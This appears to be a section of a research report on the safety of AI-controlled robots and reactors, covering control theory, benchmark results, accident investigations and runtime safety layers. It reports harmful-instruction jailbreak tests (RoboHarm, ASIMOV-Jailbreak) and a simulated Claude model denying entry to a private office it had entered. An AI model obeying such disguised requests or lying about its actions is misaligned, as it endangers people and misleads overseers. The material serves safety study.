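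At frequencies where feedback reduces errors, the logarithm of the sensitivity is negative, so it has to be positive at other frequencies, where feedback amplifies errors. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compares the control engineer to a ditch digger who moves dirt from place to place but never gets rid of any. If the plant is unstable, the integral of this logarithm over frequency equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the plant's unstable modes, so total amplification exceeds total reduction on a logarithmic scale.

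A feedback loop that reduces errors at some frequencies has to amplify them at others. Real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, so an engineer can't spread the amplification thinly over an endless range of frequencies, as the theory would allow. Suppose a loop reduces errors tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds). If the available bandwidth is 10 radians per second, the loop has to amplify errors by about 1.3 times over the rest of the range. If the available bandwidth is only 2 radians per second, it has to amplify them tenfold.

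Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that small pitch errors could double in about an eighth of a second. Its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that any controller that met the performance target would amplify some disturbances by at least 1.75 times, which violated the usual military stability margins. Several design teams using automated design tools discovered this only at the last moment. The aircraft flew under an exemption from the specification.

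Stein suggests that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the plant's growth rate. A delay limits the available bandwidth to roughly 1 divided by the delay, so a network with a 200 ms delay has about 5 radians per second and should directly control only plants where errors take at least 1.4 seconds to double. Bode's law is exact only for linear loops, and neural networks are nonlinear, but a better-trained network with the same delay would still react to old information.

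Stein also warns that limited actuators can stabilize an unstable plant only when disturbances are below a certain size. An early Saab Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989, and he cites media reports that its control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. The reactor reaches a similar limit when its cooling valve is fully open.

### Controllers that learn from their own data

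Some controllers keep learning while they run, which adds a slower feedback loop around the fast one. The controller's actions determine which data it collects, and the data determine its later actions.

This loop can preserve an error. If the reactor's optimiser wrongly estimates that yield falls above 80 °C, it never sets the temperature to 85 °C and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. The opposite mistake, treating high temperatures as safe, is more dangerous. If operators always add extra cooling when the temperature passes 90 °C, the records will contain many hot batches that ended well, and an optimiser that learns only from temperatures and outcomes may estimate that heat is harmless.

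*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this problem to the early decades of adaptive control, in which controllers adjust their own parameters. Researchers proved that such a controller's estimates can converge to false values. In 1960 Feldbaum argued that a good controller must both probe the plant to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable. Too much of either harms the other. In a reactor, probing means deliberately trying temperatures whose effects are uncertain.

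A controller can also lose estimates that were once correct. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain this using a plant with two unknown parameters; the numbers here are illustrative. Let y be the reactor's temperature as a fraction of its setpoint, so the target is 1. The plant follows y(t+1) = 0.9 × y(t) + u(t), and the controller chooses u(t) = q − p × y(t), adjusting p and q as it learns.

| p | q | Next y if y is exactly 1 | What happens to a small deviation |
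|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | Disappears in one step |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 | Shrinks by 40% per step, changing sign each time |
| 1.95 | 2.05 | 1 | Grows by 5% per step, changing sign each time |

As long as the temperature stays at its target, all three rows produce identical data, so small disturbances can slowly push p and q down the table while everything looks normal. Once p passes 1.9, the next deviation grows into an oscillation. The oscillation provides the varied data needed to improve the estimates, and the plant settles until the drift starts again, a cycle engineers call bursting.

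Theory now explains the cause of bursting and offers remedies, though designers may have been unable to predict it when they first encountered it. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, say that designers had no way of predicting it because it appears only when the controller runs the real plant. To prevent it, engineers can confine the parameters to a safe range, pull them towards a fixed value, or vary the target enough to outweigh the disturbances. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) also reproduced drift and bursting in a modern method that estimates a plant's state and parameters together, and prevented them by pulling the estimate towards a fixed starting value.

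Annaswamy and Fradkov expect neural controllers to be "highly prone" to bursting if the plant changes unexpectedly after training. They present this as an open problem rather than an experimental result. A policy with frozen weights can't drift in this way, but it also can't adapt when a gripper pad wears down. Retraining the policy on its own logs restores the feedback loop that adjusts the weights, with weeks between updates instead of milliseconds.

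Adaptive control has also played a part in a fatal accident, though not in a documented case of bursting. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* describes the 1967 death of test pilot Michael Adams in the only X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive flight control system. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* lists that system as a contributing factor but traces the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment.

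### Two controllers on one plant

Two feedback loops that are safe separately can be unstable together. Suppose one program shifts the bench arm's tool using camera images and another shifts it using measured forces. Each has one step of delay and a gain of 0.6, well below the limit of 1. If both respond to the same misalignment, the combined gain is 1.2 and the error grows by nearly 10 percent per step, which testing each program separately would not reveal.

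Disagreement between sensors causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose one controller runs the reactor's heater and another runs its cooling valve. Both aim for 80 °C, but the second controller's thermometer reads 1 °C higher. Like most industrial controllers, each keeps increasing its action for as long as it measures an error. At 79.5 °C, the first adds heat and the second adds cooling, and both continue until one reaches its limit. The temperature looks almost normal throughout, but the cooling the plant would need in a runaway reaction may already be in use.

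Learning makes it harder to check each controller. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) studies several adaptive controllers that move one object together. Data varied enough to correct a controller working alone guarantee only that the average parameter error goes to zero when controllers work as a group. One controller may overestimate the load while another underestimates it, and the motion looks right until one of them stops working. Stein points out that identical redundant channels also diverge if each runs a learning control law on its own noisy sensors. Their differences eventually exceed any threshold, so a voting system will reject a channel that has not failed.

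Engineers usually avoid such conflicts by assigning each actuator to one controller and making the outer loop much slower than the inner one. The bench arm already works this way, with 200 motor corrections for each AI decision. A setpoint optimiser needs similar spacing between its changes. If it changes the target again before the reactor has responded to the last change, it adds the same kind of delay that makes a fast loop oscillate.

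## How often do AI-controlled machines fail, and what has happened when they did?

Most published figures for AI-controlled machines give the share of attempts in which the machine completed its task. They seldom show how often the machine could have hurt someone, which it can do even while completing the task.

| | Nobody could have been hurt | Somebody could have been hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Part inserted | The arm seats the part while the worker is away | The arm seats the part after swinging past the worker's face at full speed |
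| Part not inserted | The gripper closes on air | The arm presses the part into the worker's finger |

A success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, while a safety engineer needs to know how often it moves dangerously. The two are related, since a control policy that often loses track of the part probably also makes more unexpected movements. But a policy that stops the robot whenever the image is unclear could have a low success rate and hardly any dangerous failures.

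### Success rates in current tests

General-purpose language models now control robots surprisingly well. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practised in five episodes, then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

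The average combines very different results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor, a task similar to the bench arm's job. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

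Success on these tasks is only loosely related to safety. A model passes the plant-watering task if every pot gets enough water and no more than 20 percent ends up elsewhere, so it can pass even if it pours a fifth of the water onto the floor. In the coffee task, the limit is 5 percent. A model that spills 10 percent fails, and so does one that never lifts the kettle, although only the spill could scald someone.

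Tests on real hardware give lower figures. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a benchmark by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts on average, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt; all 143 valid attempts by earlier models failed. XDOF's staff also manually label failed grasps and collisions, and a collision rate would be more useful to a safety engineer than the success rate.

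These numbers go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best available policy completes at least 80 percent of the time, a threshold that still allows one failure in five attempts. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. On precision tasks, the best policies made no measurable progress during that year, but the top policy's odds of success have risen 21-fold since.

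The results of Google DeepMind's robot models depend heavily on the task. The figures below are the company's own, as reported in 凤凰网, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

| Task | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting metal brackets on a car production line | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
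| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Precise insertion, with a two-armed robot and grippers | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% |
| Picking things up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 45.7% |
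| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

To screw in a bulb, the robot must align the thread before turning it, whereas a bulb being unscrewed is already aligned. The insertion figure means that about one attempt in ten fails. On a bench that handles 1,000 parts a day, that would be about 104 daily failures, most of them presumably harmless.

The 96 percent success rate comes from the pilot on working Mercedes-Benz lines, which makes it more relevant to industry than a laboratory figure. But Google did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网. The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 both come to 96 percent, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 20 percent in the first case and only about 5 percent in the second.

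*SRT-H* (2025) tested a surgical robot in which one learned policy chose the next step and described it in words, and a second turned the words into motion. Without human help, the robot clipped and cut the vessels of all eight pig gallbladders in the test. Eight trials are too few to rule out a high failure rate, because a robot that fails 31 percent of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty. The organs were also outside the body, so the test did not include bleeding or breathing motion, and a wrong cut could not harm a patient.

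The failure rate also depends on how engineers connect the model to the machine. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised an already trained controller.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark on which the best of four general models scored 76.28 percent. On jobs such as opening doors and pouring, all four did worse than a policy built for robots. When the researchers withheld measurements of how far each action had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

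### From success rates to mistakes per day

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calls a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time a technical feat. At that rate, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day.

It also matters whether the 99 percent refers to movements or to whole tasks. If a robot gets 99 percent of its movements right, a task takes 20 movements, and any mistake ruins the task, the robot completes about 82 percent (0.99²⁰) of its tasks. A robot that can notice a mistake and retry completes more, so two robots with the same error rate per movement can have very different success rates on whole tasks.

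To get from mistakes to danger, an engineer needs more factors:

dangerous events per day = movements × error rate × share of errors that could injure someone within reach × share of time someone is within reach × share that the safeguards miss.

Suppose that 5 percent of the bench arm's mistakes could injure a person within reach, and that the worker's hands are within reach a tenth of the time. The arm's 100 mistakes a day then produce one dangerous event every two days. If the safeguards miss one in 1,000 of these events, one gets through every 2,000 days. The percentages are illustrative, but cutting any one of these factors tenfold has the same effect as cutting the network's mistakes tenfold.

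Success rates measure only how often the AI makes mistakes, and the other factors that determine the danger are mostly unknown. Multiplying the factors together also assumes that they are independent, which is optimistic. People often reach into a machine because it has dropped or jammed something, so the arm's mistake can itself bring a hand within reach. If a worker's hands are there during half of the arm's mistakes rather than a tenth, the danger is five times as great at the same error rate.

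### Tests of physical-safety judgement

Other benchmarks measure whether a model recognizes dangerous actions. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV covers what the company calls semantic safety, the common-sense rules that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. A robot could do any of these things without excessive speed or force, so conventional limits on speed and force would not prevent them.

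Newer versions test behaviour as well as judgement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to the software that moves the robot, whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain.

ASIMOV-Jailbreak consists of hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2. Argon's score does not apply to the model that moved the robot's arms in the Mercedes-Benz pilot.

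Results are much worse when a model controls an actual arm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, which the group Robocurve published in September 2026. The researchers repeatedly asked three AI policies controlling real two-armed robots to do five hazardous tasks. The policies explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were spread evenly, each model was asked to do each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time.

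The figure in the title of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, does not quite match the 22 refusals in 300 trials, which leave at most 93 percent. The 97 percent presumably covers a different set of trials. Both figures include failed attempts, and clumsiness may have prevented some of the damage, though it will prevent less as models get more skilful.

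RoboHarm tested whether models would obey a harmful request, but the worker at the bench arm is more likely to be hurt when the model carries out a harmless request badly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

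The researchers attribute much of the difference to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. A rule against giving knives to toddlers doesn't help if the model has not detected the toddler or the knife. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the numbers are not real-world rates. The comparison between writing and acting is still informative because it tested the same models in the same situations. It suggests that a developer can't establish a robot's safety by asking its planner questions.

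Lindahl (2025) reports on a study in which language models, tested in writing, overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer Claude models' written answers suggest that this weakness has shrunk.

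### A state estimate that kept changing

The most thorough accident investigations involve cars and aircraft, which carry data recorders and have official investigators. These machines differ from a benchtop robot arm, but they have the same chain of sensors, state estimation, decision and actuators, so an investigator can locate the part that failed.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it never predicted that path correctly.

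About 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at about 39 mph, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms often triggered such manoeuvres. The software was also designed not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had switched off the car maker's emergency braking system.

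At 43 mph, the car was about 23 metres from the point of impact when 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² over that distance instead of pausing would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph, if the brakes had responded at once. The brakes worked throughout. The state estimate failed first, and then a rule kept the actuators from responding once the estimate had become useful.

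The Safety Board named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### A manoeuvre chosen for the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. The accident ended Cruise's robotaxi service in the city.

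Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the road. That response is sensible when two cars have scraped each other. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as a person.

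The error was therefore in the car's estimate of what had just happened, and the decision to pull over would have been correct if that estimate had been right. The accident also shows that the safe state depends on the situation. Pulling over is usually safer than staying stopped in traffic, but in this case staying stopped was safer, and the car moved.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response. It estimated in the recall notice that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test programme of a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss a fault that rare, whatever its success rate.

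### One sensor with authority over a powerful actuator

MCAS, the flight-control function central to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did not use AI. It is a useful case here because its decision rule was simple and known, so the only question is how much control a designer should give a component that can receive a wrong input.

MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over roughly ten seconds. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

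On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The pilots countered MCAS repeatedly, but it could activate again a few seconds after they stopped trimming, and it did so more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, where one sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the other never read more than 15.3. The two crashes killed 346 people.

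Feedback could not remove this sensor's bias, and MCAS could also overpower the pilots who could see that the reading was wrong. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and stay inactive if they disagree. It now activates only once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. None of these changes made the faulty sensor more reliable. A designer could apply all three to the reactor's optimiser by comparing two thermometers, allowing one limited change at a time and leaving the operator enough cooling to reverse it.

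### Cases without an established cause

Industrial robot accidents seldom lead to public reports of that quality. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea, grabbed a man and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run. Many news reports said that the robot mistook him for a box of peppers, and some presented the death as an AI failure.

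That account came from the first days after the accident. It could describe a learned vision system that misrecognized a person, but it could equally describe a simple presence sensor, which responds to anything in its beam. There is stronger evidence that a man was within reach of a powered robot that could move. The procedure for isolating the robot from its power may have failed, in which case a better vision system would not have fixed the problem.

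Some more recent cases are allegations, not findings. In November 2025 the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. In another lawsuit that became public in 2025, a technician alleged that an industrial robot at a Tesla factory had struck him and knocked him unconscious two years earlier. That case involves an ordinary industrial arm, so it is not evidence about learned controllers.

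### What accident records leave out

Near misses are the largest gap in the public record. Anthropic describes one at its own event, where a robot dog careened towards a group of programmers and the organizer grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anyone. The robot did as instructed, so the fault was in the command rather than the legs. US employers must report a worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye to the federal safety regulator. This event involved none of these, and it is public only because Anthropic chose to write about it.

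Injury records also omit the number of hours or movements during which an injury could have happened. Suppose one factory reports two injuries from ten AI-controlled arms and another reports two from a thousand conventional ones. The first factory has a hundred times as many injuries per arm, but that could be because its arms ran around the clock beside people while the others stood behind fences. About 5 million industrial robots are in use, according to Rachman and colleagues, and most of them repeat a single task. Conventional robots will therefore account for most accidents even if AI-controlled ones are more dangerous per hour.

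That exposure is growing fast. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, so accidents could rise steeply even if each robot gets safer.

The US road-safety regulator requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but it warns that its counts are not adjusted for distance driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, so Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the company, could compare 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. No comparable calculation exists for AI-controlled robot arms, so accident data cannot show whether they are more or less dangerous than conventional ones.

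A third gap is information about what caused the robot to move. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching descriptions of fatal accidents for robot-related words. In most of them, a robot mounted in place struck the victim while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Such descriptions can show that a robot moved, but usually not whether the movement came from a fixed program, a learned policy or a person with a remote control. To find out, an investigator would need the sensor data, the model version, the model's proposed action and the command that reached the motors, all with synchronized timestamps.

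Good recordings help only if the company discloses what they show. Within hours of the crash, Cruise had video of its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, but its first reports to the federal regulator left the dragging out. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

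## Can a separate safety layer make up for an unreliable AI component?

No current learned controller is reliable enough to work beside a person without other safeguards. Engineers therefore often accept that the controller will make mistakes and put a safety layer between it and the actuators. This separate component checks each action the AI proposes and blocks, changes or replaces unsafe ones. It can be much simpler than the AI, because predicting whether a motion will cause a collision is easier than working out how to insert a part. If the layer works, the AI's mistakes slow the work instead of causing injuries, and the factory can install a newer network without redoing the whole safety argument.

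### The Simplex design

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new, complex controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. With an AI component, it works like this:

1. The AI controller proposes an action. The safety argument doesn't depend on the action being a good one.
2. A monitor calculates whether a fallback controller could still bring the machine back to safety after that action. The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.
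3. If it could, the AI's action goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
4. The AI gets control back once the machine is well away from danger.

The monitor has to act before the machine is in danger, while the fallback controller can still succeed. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller is certain to succeed.

Suppose the reactor's fallback controller opens the cooling valve fully, which at 80 °C removes three times the heat the reaction gives off. As before, the reaction's heat doubles with every 10 °C rise, while the cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the 20 °C cooling water.

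| Temperature | Heat from the reaction | Heat removed by full cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1 | 3 |
| 90 °C | 2 | 3.5 |
| 100 °C | 4 | 4 |
| 110 °C | 8 | 4.5 |

Full cooling works only below 100 °C. If the vessel is in danger only at 130 °C, a monitor that switches to full cooling only then is 30 degrees too late. If the reactor warms by a degree a minute and the valve takes two minutes to have an effect, the monitor has to switch at 98 °C. If the thermometer may also read 3 °C low, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 95 °C.

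Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design into two real machines. One was a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. The monitor used the pendulum's angles and speeds to compute an index that stays below 1 inside the recoverable region. When the index reached 1, a conventional fallback controller took over from the neural network and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly. The monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the network's output arrived late. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards falling and the fallback controller recovered it.

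This monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one. A single bad command could therefore, in principle, have moved the pendulum out of the recoverable region between checks. The researchers accepted this risk because their estimate of the region was cautious and this never happened in their tests.

The other machine was a rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safety layer limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s before stopping it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer triggered a stop within 100 ms.

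### A braking filter for the arm

The rover's speed limits came from experiment, but for the bench arm an engineer can calculate them. Suppose the tool moves towards a fixture at speed v. After the safety layer detects the need to stop, the tool continues at full speed for a delay τ and then brakes at a rate a. It stops in time if

v × τ + v² / (2a) ≤ d − e,

where d is the measured distance to the fixture and e is the largest possible error in that measurement. Solving for the highest allowed speed gives

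v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2a(d − e)).

With a delay of 0.1 s and braking at 5 m/s², the limits are as follows.

| Measured distance | Speed limit if e is 0.05 m | Speed limit if e is 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.7 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.4 m/s | No approach allowed |

The filter lets commands below the speed limit through unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit. The bench arm never exceeds 1 m/s, so the filter starts to slow it 0.25 m from the fixture with the better position estimate and 0.4 m away with the worse one. A poor estimate makes the arm slower but no less safe, as long as the error never exceeds e.

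The 0.1 s covers the layer's own sensor, its calculation and the start of braking. A stop command from the bench arm's neural network could take 0.4 s, which would lower the speed limit at half a metre from 1.7 to 0.9 m/s. The formula assumes the fixture stands still. If the obstacle is a hand that may move towards the tool, the layer has to subtract the distance the hand could cover before the tool stops from the gap between them.

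### Control barrier functions

The braking filter handles one direction and one obstacle. Control barrier functions extend the idea to motion in many directions. Engineers define a function h of the machine's state x that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe ones. For the arm, h could be the distance to the fixture minus a margin. The filter then requires every action to satisfy

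dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. (The general form allows other increasing functions of h in place of γ × h.) The inequality lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the machine starts in a safe state and the model of its motion is exact, h never becomes negative.

At each control step, the filter looks for the action u closest to the AI's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0.

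The action affects the result through dh/dt. For many robots this relation is linear, so the search is a quadratic program, a type of problem computers solve very quickly.

Suppose h is 0.2 m and γ is 2 per second, so the tool may approach the fixture at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the AI commands 1 m/s towards the fixture and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the fixture to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the AI commands 0.3 m/s towards the fixture, the filter changes nothing.

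A larger γ lets the arm get closer before it slows down, but it has to brake harder. While the filter is holding the tool at its limit, the required deceleration is γ × v. At 1 m/s, if the arm can brake at no more than 5 m/s², γ cannot exceed 5 even with no delay. With γ at 10, the filter would send commands that the motors can't follow, and the guarantee would fail.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also list practical weaknesses of filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Near the boundary, a small change in the state can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out actuators. The search may also have no solution. If a fixture is on one side of the arm and a hand approaches from the other, there may be no motion that satisfies both constraints.

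### Barrier filters on real arms

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a real arm that put a sponge in a basket or closed a drawer, with an obstacle in the way. Two vision-language-action models controlled the arm. Without the filter, models trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter, the arm had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. That is a strong result, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. The obstacles also stood still, and the filter modelled only the end of the arm.

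In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) also covered the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tested with moving objects. Software fitted an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the obstacle and tracked it with a camera. The filter kept five ellipsoids on the arm from touching the obstacle's ellipsoid. The calculation took about 2 ms. In simulation, a collision meant the robot had moved the obstacle by more than 1 mm.

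| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulated runs that completed the task | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Simulated runs that completed it without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real runs in which the arm touched the object | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real runs that completed the task | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter prevented more than half of the collisions, which is useful but far from enough to protect a person. Better sensing would not have solved the problem. In one set of simulations, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4 to 18.4 percent. The filter's calculations ignored the object's speed and only approximated the forearm's motion. The simulated objects moved at no more than 50 mm/s, while a person's hand can easily move 20 times as fast.

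### Shields for discrete choices

Some AI components choose from a short list of actions, such as "start the cooling" or "add the catalyst". A filter can't replace "add the catalyst" with a slightly safer version of it. Engineers can instead use a shield, which lists the allowed actions for every state. Software can build the list by working backwards from harm:

1. Mark every harmful state, such as a runaway reaction.
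2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Suppose the reactor's cooling takes five minutes to start, and without it the reaction runs away three minutes after the catalyst goes in. If the catalyst goes in while the cooling is off, the temperature is normal at first, but no available action can prevent a runaway, so step 2 marks this state. The shield blocks the catalyst until the cooling is running. A temperature alarm would detect the problem too late to prevent the runaway.

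A shield depends on a correct model of what each action can lead to. Its table of states also grows quickly, since ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states. Shields therefore work better for checking a planner's choice of steps than for checking the fine motion of an arm.

### When the safety argument can leave out the AI

A safety layer is most valuable if its guarantee holds whatever the AI does. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved in a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, that three conditions are enough for such a guarantee.

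The AI must have no path to the actuators except through the safety layer. In Nesti and colleagues' machines, the network ran in an isolated part of the computer that could not reach the motors directly. A software rule can also create a bypass. If the layer skips its check whenever the AI reports high confidence, commands that are confidently wrong reach the actuators unchecked.

The fallback controller must be certified, meaning engineers have established in advance that it keeps the machine safe whatever state the machine is in when the controller has to take over. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter doesn't meet this condition, because it executes the AI's original action when the search has no solution. They therefore present the reduction in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee.

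Finally, the layer must certify a whole set of allowed actions instead of testing each proposal separately, because many AI planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else. Suppose every proposal in the current situation is unsafe and the layer wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance that the layer accepts at least one of k proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which rises with each new proposal.

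| Proposals | Chance that an unsafe one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Software that generates 50 candidate motions and executes the first one to pass runs this risk at every decision, even if the AI isn't trying to defeat the check. If the layer's errors are identical for all proposals, the chance stays at 5 percent, but engineers can seldom count on that.

The braking filter avoids the problem because it uses a single distance estimate to calculate that every speed up to 1.7 m/s is safe. The estimate may be wrong, but the chance of that doesn't rise with the number of speeds the AI proposes.

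When the estimate covers several quantities, they must all be right at the same time. Wan and colleagues point out that if 13 independent measurements are each within their limits 95 percent of the time, all 13 are within their limits together only 51 percent of the time.

If all three conditions hold, then over a whole period of operation

chance of breaking the safety rule ≤ Γ + Σε + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the layer's estimated range, and η is the chance that the advance certification fails. The middle term adds up ε, the chance at each decision that the layer's calculation allows an action it shouldn't. The bench arm makes 144,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so even an ε of one in a million would add 14 percentage points to the bound. If the layer uses a fixed calculation that always gives the right set for a given estimate, ε is zero and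 the term disappears.

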